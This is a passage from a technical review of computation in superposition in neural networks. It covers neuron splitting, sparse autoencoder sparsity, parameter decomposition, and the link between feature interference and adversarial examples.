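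Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that later layers use a nonlinear function of the name. But it examines a direction in the residual stream and doesn't identify the neurons that compute the feature or what else those neurons do.

### Interference, width and performance

If features in superposition interfere because they share neurons, giving them more neurons should also improve performance. Kong and colleagues, who split each neuron in their Boolean networks into several with separate inputs, tried the same on image classifiers, keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Two features with k inputs each collide in a neuron only if all 2k inputs reach it. Dividing each neuron's inputs at random among α neurons therefore reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of α^(2k−1), which is 128 when each feature has four inputs and each neuron is split in two.

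Splitting neurons improved accuracy on all four image datasets. On one with 100 classes, a network of 32 neurons split four ways matched the accuracy of an unsplit network with about 1.2 times as many weights. The gains were largest in narrow networks and shrank as width grew, but shrank less when the number of classes also grew. Splitting at random worked about as well as splitting by estimated features, which is consistent with the idea that reducing collisions matters more than grouping features correctly. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the gains. The networks were all small classifiers, some of which took features from a frozen image model as input, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to later work.

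*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares loss with width in language models. It starts with a toy model with m features and n dimensions, where the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Without superposition, the network stores the n most common features and drops the rest, so the loss falls as 1/n^(α−1). With strong superposition, it stores all m features, and the loss comes from squared overlaps between feature directions, which fall as 1/n for a wide range of α.

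The two cases are easy to distinguish in language models. If each token counts as a feature, α is close to 1, so without superposition the loss should hardly fall with width. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, allowing a separate constant for loss that doesn't depend on size. The rest of the loss fell with width n as 1/n^0.91 (±0.04 in the exponent), so doubling the width removes about 47% of it. The published scaling results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a similar exponent, 0.88. The squared overlaps between token directions also fell roughly as 1/n.

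All of this evidence concerns storage. The overlaps are between rows of the output layer, which gives each possible next token a score, and the toy model has no layers that compute anything. Larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to the computing layers falls at a similar rate. A network's capacity to compute also grows with its width, so the loss curve can't show whether storage or computation is the limit.

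The 1/n overlaps are weak evidence of anything learned, because random directions have them too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a control in which autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised copy of a language model had average interference within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum in all ten layers compared. So the excess interference in released autoencoders comes from what the models learned, and training doesn't spread features out as evenly as possible. This may be because features that rarely occur together can overlap with little harm.

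### Other reasons for neurons with several meanings

Superposition is not the only reason a neuron might respond to unrelated things. There are at least three others.

- *Rotation.* The feature directions may be perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons. This is more plausible in the residual stream than in MLP layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so gives training a reason to line features up with neurons.
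- *Accidents of training.* Two features can settle on the same neuron by chance even when there are neurons to spare. If 100 features each landed on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share one.
- *Composition.* A probe may need several neurons because the feature is made of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons related to a person's sport, to their gender and to whether they are alive. A probe for living female footballers would need all three, although none of them has to be in superposition.

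The texts that most strongly activate a neuron can also mislead researchers about what it responds to. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that such texts form coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for real neurons. The strongest examples can also make a neuron look far more specialised than it is. For the neuron that fires on "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 in a ten-billion-token sample were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

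These explanations can all be true of the same network. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model, so a neuron having several meanings is weak evidence that its layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

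## How realistic sparse Boolean features are

Most of the theory assumes that features are Boolean and independent, that few are active at once, that each has a single direction, and that the designer knows what they are. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* lists some of these assumptions among its limitations. It covers only Boolean functions of very sparse inputs, which do not fully capture the continuous values in modern models.

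### Yes/no values

The work that introduced the U-AND layer first suggested that phrase detectors and induction heads in language models are probably Boolean. An induction head is a unit of an attention layer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" after the next "Harry". Described this way, the head checks a yes/no condition, namely whether the current token has appeared before.

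One commenter on that work guessed that most computation in language models is closer to continuous than to Boolean, and doubted both examples, though without having studied either closely in real models. The commenter had the impression that induction heads also do many other things, and that even when they continue a repeated pattern, they seem to use heuristics that depend partly on meaning. A yes/no condition on matching tokens would miss those heuristics.

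Some small networks compute with continuous values. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to work out in which direction one US city lies from another (north-west, for example). A linear probe on the cities' vectors predicted the map coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the vector directions that carry the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%, about chance for four quadrants. They designed the task to encourage this solution, so the result does not show how common continuous values are in language models.

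A commenter on the rotation circuits, which pair a yes/no indicator with a continuous vector, argued that language models contain a similar mixture. These models seem to compute near-binary signals for when a circuit should run, separately from the circuit itself. The known-entity feature in Gemma is one example. The evidence that the signals are separate is stronger than the evidence that they take only two values. Ferrando and colleagues selected features that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other, but an active feature can still vary in strength.

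If features are continuous, the AND neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) no longer works as intended. It outputs 1 when x is 2 and y is 0, and 0 when both are 0.5. The deep Boolean constructions would also fail, since they rely on rounding every value to 0 or 1. The error estimates for packing small circuits would still hold because they already allow continuous values. The counting bound on parameters would hold too, because a network that must handle continuous inputs must also handle inputs of 0 and 1, so it needs at least as many bits as one that handles only 0 and 1.

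### Few active features

Estimates of the number of active features per token usually come from sparse autoencoders, but the researcher often chooses that number. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses dictionaries of 131,072 features and keeps exactly the 32 strongest on each input.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, looked for a way to tell whether an autoencoder is set to the right number of active features. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. Autoencoders set to 11 recovered the true features, but those set to 5 learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Mixing makes the learned directions overlap more, and the average overlap was lowest at 11.

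They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active per token, and probes restricted to a few dictionary features worked best at around 200. For a second type of autoencoder, tested on Gemma, the overlap was lowest at 250 to 300 active features. Many public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active features per token, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too few.

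They caution that the overlap measure is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the exact one, because it is nearly flat over a wide range. The figure of 200 also covers everything the model carries at a token, and a given layer may use only part of it. Fifty is therefore a cautious value for the bounds, and the table also gives 10 and 200 for comparison.

| Quantity | 10 active | 50 active | 200 active |
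|---|---|---|---|
| Extra width factor s·2^s in the exact Boolean construction | 10,240 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁶² |
| Gates per level above which the approximate Boolean construction saves neurons | 1 million | 16 billion | 64 trillion |
| Circuits of width 10 that fit in 10,000 neurons, n²/(z²c²) | 10,000 | 400 | 25 |
| Dimensions needed to read 32,768 yes/no features on almost every input | 450 | 2,700 | 12,200 |

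With 50 active features, Adler and Shavit's exact construction would need about 2 × 10²² neurons to compute a million gates, whereas one neuron per gate would take a million. The approximate construction of Hänni and colleagues degrades more slowly as the number of active features grows, but the sizes in the second row underestimate the neurons it needs because they omit constants and logarithmic factors.

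The third row uses the estimate from *Circuits in Superposition 2* for a network that must work on every input. Dedicated neurons would allow 1,000 circuits, so sharing neurons is worse when 50 circuits are active. Ignoring logarithms, sharing helps only if n/c is above z², which for 50 active circuits of width 10 requires more than 25,000 neurons. If the network only has to work on almost every input, and the largest error is limited to half the signal, the same kind of estimate gives about 640 circuits, which is still fewer than 1,000. However, z counts active circuits, not active features, and one circuit may use many features. Nobody can count the active circuits in a language model without first identifying them.

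For comparison with the last row, Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, which by this formula would support only about 43 active features. The formula somewhat overestimates the required width, but even with a correction for finite size, 200 active features need about 8,700 dimensions. So either the model has fewer than 200 active features, or it tolerates frequent readout errors, or its features don't have the equal strengths and random directions that the formula assumes.

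The counting bound still holds if features are less sparse, because a network that handles denser inputs must also handle the sparse ones used in the proof. The storage bounds also hold, with larger values of s. Lower sparsity weakens the constructions most.

### Independent features

Features in language are strongly correlated. Words for months occur together, and so do the names of the members of a band. Correlation would do no harm by itself if feature directions were random. In the model of Li and colleagues, every set of ten active features is equally likely to cause an error, whether or not those features usually occur together. But training can adjust the directions to the correlations, which can help or hurt.

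Suppose two features x and y nearly always occur together, and a network stores both in a single number, (x + y)/2. Reading either feature from that number gives 0 when neither is active and 1 when both are. Half of that 1 comes from the other feature, so the interference helps. In the rare case where only x is active, the reading for both features is 0.5.

Prieto and colleagues found this effect with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. They then trained autoencoders to compress these yes/no lists into far fewer dimensions. One autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in context (R² above 0.5) but hardly at all when each word appeared alone. In 81% of test blocks containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles",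 a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed the false signal for it.

Weight decay favours this arrangement. If each feature has its own nearly orthogonal direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to about one per feature, or 10,000 here. If the network stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is about one per dimension. Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings formed clusters in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned with weight decay.

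The same overlaps are harmful when a feature's usual companions appear without it. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 50 active features disturb a readout by about 0.2, because their effects have random signs and partly cancel. If all 50 effects have the same sign, they add up to 1.6, which is larger than the signal. A layer that computes ANDs is especially vulnerable to this, because an AND of two related features is useful only for the cases where one appears without the other.

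Features in a deep network can't all stay independent, because ANDs that share an input are correlated. If ten of a million independent features are active and "x AND y" is true, "x AND z" is nearly 90,000 times as likely to be true as it would be otherwise. Independence would also make ANDs of randomly chosen pairs nearly useless. With 200 of 32,768 features active, a layer computing 32,768 such ANDs would have only about one true output. Computing the AND of every pair would give 19,900 true outputs, far too many to store in a layer of realistic width. To keep the number of active features steady, a network has to compute ANDs of pairs that occur together, or copy features forward.

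Guarantees that cover every input with at most s active features, such as the exact Boolean construction and the worst-case storage bounds, hold however the features are correlated. The basic counting bound also holds, but the error-tolerant version is weaker in practice because it depends on testing the network on inputs that activate exactly one pair, and such inputs may never occur in real text. Estimates that rely on errors having random signs, such as the noise limit on error correction layers and the propagation error in packed circuits, do not directly apply to correlated features. Real networks could do better or worse than these estimates.

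### One direction per feature

Some properties seem to need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Replacing the part of the activation in such a subspace changed the model's answers on two tasks, so the model uses that subspace.

The circle may instead come from how often months occur together. In Wikipedia text, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Prieto and colleagues showed that this pattern alone makes their autoencoders arrange the twelve months in a circle, although each month is a separate yes/no feature. They suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its features occur together. Circles in networks that do modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock) don't match, because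 no two of the inputs are correlated. Those circles reflect continuous values that the network uses. It is still unclear which explanation applies to language models.

The two explanations imply different limits on computation. If months are twelve directions 30 degrees apart on a circle, a text that mentions January and March gives readings of 1.5 for January, 1.73 for February and 1.5 for March. February has the highest reading even though the text doesn't mention it. This code works well only if one month is active at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for a date but not for a paragraph about winter.

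Circles also make features harder to count. A dictionary might list twelve month features when it could represent the month with two numbers, which exaggerates how many features the layer holds. Several neighbouring dictionary features may also be active for one position on a curve, so the 200 active features in Gemma may correspond to fewer underlying properties.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) searched one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5 for multidimensional structures. It used autoencoders whose features are quadratic functions of the activations, so one feature can cover a curved surface. With a sparsity penalty, most features needed very few dimensions, but a minority needed more. The results depended on the autoencoder's constraints, and features used many dimensions when simple structure was not required. The dominant concepts were often close to linear.

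*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes interference caused only by limited space from interference that reflects a relationship between features, as when the options in a hand game share a subspace. A method that returns each option as a separate vector loses that relationship.

Dictionaries also leave part of each activation vector unexplained. Researchers call this part dark matter, and methods that trace computations through a dictionary must include it as a separate error term. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some of the error is nonlinear and may be systematic. If so, adding more single directions might not remove it.

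Small circuits can be packed into a larger network even when features do not each have a single direction, because each circuit can use several numbers per layer, as the rotation circuits did. The AND constructions do need one direction per feature, so an earlier layer would first have to turn a position on a curve into yes/no answers. The counting bound still holds because it counts functions, whatever geometry the network uses. But specifying a function of continuous values precisely takes more bits than specifying an AND, so fewer such functions fit into the same weights.

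### Known features

The designer of a construction knows its features, but researchers have to infer the features of a trained network. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) argues from theory that the activations of a network trained to classify are the true features multiplied by an unknown matrix, and that sparse coding could undo this mixing. Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem behind the claim about activations assumes as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

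Sparse coding also needs the right level of sparsity, and a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the level is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder the true directions of their 50 artificial features but allowed only 5 to be active at a time instead of the correct 11. Its squared error was 4.88, while an autoencoder trained under the same limit had an error of 2.73, even though its features were mixtures of the true ones. Researchers who choose the autoencoder with the lower error would therefore reject the one with the true features.

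Measuring s, the number of active features, requires a dictionary of features, and training a good dictionary requires roughly the right s. The theorems hold whether or not anyone knows the features, but applying them to a language model requires estimates of m and s that already assume sparse features with one direction each.

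## What computation in superposition means for decomposing and auditing networks

Researchers would like to audit a network by dividing it into parts and examining them one at a time. Neurons are poor parts when several functions share them. Directions in activation space have a different weakness, because they describe a layer's results but not the weights that produced them.

In the feature-channel and packed-circuit constructions, each weight matrix is a sum of contributions from individual functions. Parameter decomposition tries to recover these contributions from the weights. It assumes that trained networks also have this structure, which has been conjectured but not proved.

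### Splitting weights into mechanisms

The method should split the weights of the nine-neuron layer that computes twelve ANDs into twelve matrices, one per gate. These add up to the layer's full weight matrix, which has 9 rows (neurons) and 24 columns (inputs). Each of the twelve has rank one, meaning it reads one weighted sum of the inputs and sends the result in one fixed direction. The matrix for "a AND b" adds a and b and sends the total to the three neurons in that gate's channel. When only a and b are active, the other eleven matrices output zero, so deleting any of them changes nothing. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, gives nine pieces here, none of which matches a single gate. Braun and colleagues note that SVD can't identify mechanisms in superposition.

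Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains a set of components that add up to the network's weights. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input, keeps the k most important, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. A penalty discourages complicated components. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only for a narrow range of k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

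Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these steps with a cheaper procedure.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows.
2. For each input, use small auxiliary networks to give every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact, and if g is 0, it can lose any fraction of its strength.
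4. Train the subcomponents and the auxiliary networks so that the altered network still gives the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

A subcomponent should then keep a high g only if the output depends on it. Finding mechanisms that span several layers also requires grouping the subcomponents that work together.

Randomly removing unneeded components prevents a trivial solution. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. When any combination of unneeded components may be left in, the invented components corrupt each other's outputs.

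Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They removed subcomponents at random and also searched for the removals that do the most damage. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them matter at any one token. Keeping only those raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached with about 12% of its training compute.

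The decomposition is also fragile, because removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents greatly changes the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps it was 25, meaning the predictions had almost nothing in common.

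Researchers can already use the subcomponents to edit a model, though not yet better than they can with ordinary training. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". They chose this behaviour because few subcomponents seemed to be involved in it. A small add-on trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, while one trained on ten examples disturbed unrelated text more than the manual edit.

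### Can there be more mechanisms than rows or columns?

In a forum discussion of the stochastic method, one commenter had the impression that it can't split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix's larger dimension. If so, it would fail in the case that matters for superposition, such as a layer of 200 neurons that reads 100 numbers and computes with 500 concepts. A developer of the method replied that it has no such limit. The developer conceded that none of the published toy models showed this directly, but reported a very preliminary result in which one matrix of a tiny language model split into far more subcomponents than its larger dimension.

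Linear algebra supports part of each position. Any number of rank-one matrices can add up to a given matrix, and the nine-neuron layer has more mechanisms than rows. The number of columns is a firmer limit. If each subcomponent is the only one needed on some input, and all the others read exactly zero on that input, there can't be more subcomponents than columns. Beyond that number, unneeded subcomponents must read small nonzero values, and removing them is harmless only if something downstream absorbs the difference.

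A layer's input weights feed neurons whose thresholds can absorb noise, but its output weights have no threshold directly after them. The commenter complained that the method left one toy model's output matrix whole, and the developer answered that this was expected. Reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise, so a network should mostly use its output weights as a single linear map.

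In the 2026 language model, each layer has six weight matrices of rank at most 768, so their ranks sum to at most 4,608. Each layer uses between 848 and 3,709 subcomponents, which is below that limit. A single matrix could still use more subcomponents than its rank, but the layer totals don't show whether any does.

Tests on networks with known answers are also incomplete. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey report that the stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all their toy models. One of these was the compressed computation model, whose advantage later turned out to come from a hidden linear term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on their 50-neuron network but report no results yet. Success there would still leave the column question open, because that network has 100 functions and 100 input columns.

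Decomposition methods that only minimise the number of active subcomponents may also fail to separate the circuits in Gibson's ping-pong construction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. Circuits that start from the same neurons add up to a matrix that also has rank one, so such a method could merge them and return 8 groups instead of 64 circuits. To discourage this, their 2026 method multiplies the penalty on each use of a subcomponent by a factor that grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. Splitting a group into eight equally common circuits lowers this factor by about 3. The argument is theoretical, and they don't report a test on the ping-pong network.

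### How long a complete account would be

The counting bound allows a layer of n neurons to compute up to order n²/log n arbitrarily chosen features. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. At 8 bits per weight, the bound allows it to compute any list of up to about a million pairwise ANDs of a million input features. A complete account of one layer might therefore need more than 300 entries per neuron. The maximum grows almost with the square of the width, so a dictionary with a fixed number of features per neuron would cover a smaller share of that maximum in wider networks.

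The claim that trained networks come near this maximum is a conjecture. If one did, and its functions followed no pattern, a complete list of those functions would take as many bits as the weights.

Parameter decomposition faces the same problem. In the 2026 model, each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. Ten thousand subcomponents take 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices. The description is shorter for individual inputs, where the 205 subcomponents that matter contain only 1 to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices. An auditor could study one behaviour at a time this way. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This takes much less computing power but would miss any mechanism that runs only on other data.

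Counting everything a probe can read would lengthen the list of a network's features. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem about random layers could explain why researchers can read the exclusive or of arbitrary concepts from language models. They also warn that a direction can explain most of a concept's variance even if the model doesn't use that direction, and that many features found by sparse autoencoders may be unused in this way. The theorem doesn't show how common such features are in trained models.

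### What a sparse dictionary leaves out

A sparse dictionary describes each activation vector with a few active features and drops the rest. In the random-subset layer with 10,000 neurons, an input with three active features makes three ANDs true but gives nearly 3,000 others a false reading of about 0.2. A dictionary that lists the three true ANDs omits all the false readings. The omission is harmless if the next layer applies a threshold of 0.5 to each AND. But a neuron that adds up ten false readings receives 2, the same as from two true ANDs. The dictionary would then predict the right answer where the network makes a mistake.

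Small false signals also made the hand-coded rotation circuits fail, although a description listing only the active circuits would have predicted correct rotations.

Trained networks may be better at suppressing small errors. Hänni and colleagues expect networks that compute in superposition to need error correction, which would make their outputs insensitive to small changes in the activations. They cite follow-up experiments that found such insensitive regions, called plateaus, in GPT-2, and consider them weak evidence for error correction. Within a plateau, dropping small interference terms would barely change the output.

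The total loss from a dictionary can still be large. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features reduced performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. This figure doesn't separate the loss caused by interference from the loss caused by missing features.

Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless argue that a decomposition does not have to include every small term. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add a random error of about 0.001 to some value. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. If an adversary deletes only the circuits with negative errors, the total rises to about 4. To stay accurate after every such deletion, a decomposition would have to list all 10,000 circuits as active. They prefer the much shorter list, which is wrong only in extremely rare cases. They say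 they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the changes that researchers expect to make.

This standard is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour but weaker for an audit that has to cover inputs chosen by an attacker, who can look for the rare cases.

### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Random testing can miss failures caused by interference. In the random-subset layer with 1,000 input features, roughly 1,000 combinations of a pair and two unrelated features produce a false AND. These account for about 2,000 failing inputs among the 166 million with three active features, or one in 80,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, while someone who knows the weights can search for one directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the same distinction for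 trained networks. Sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural data never produces.

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains an early test of this idea, in networks that only store features and read them back. An attacker can disturb one feature's readout by simultaneously changing every feature that overlaps with it. For a change of fixed length, the largest effect on the readout before the ReLU is √(1 + S) times what it would be without superposition, where S is the sum of the squared overlaps. For m features with random directions in n dimensions, S is about m/n, so a million features in 10,000 dimensions would give a factor of about 10.

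The experiment attacked the model with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about extending this result to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples (small input changes that fool a network) without superposition. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as the input.

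Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and training against attacks reduced both. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and dropped when they formed pairs with opposite directions. The attack-trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

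Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence that superposition makes ResNet18, a real image classifier, vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in versions trained on such attacks, and interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They could not test the causal link because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

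*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern. It estimates the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation is distributed among its features. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, training against attacks increased both this number and the networks' robustness. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. This contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability, though both this measure and the one for ResNet18 depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover a network's features.
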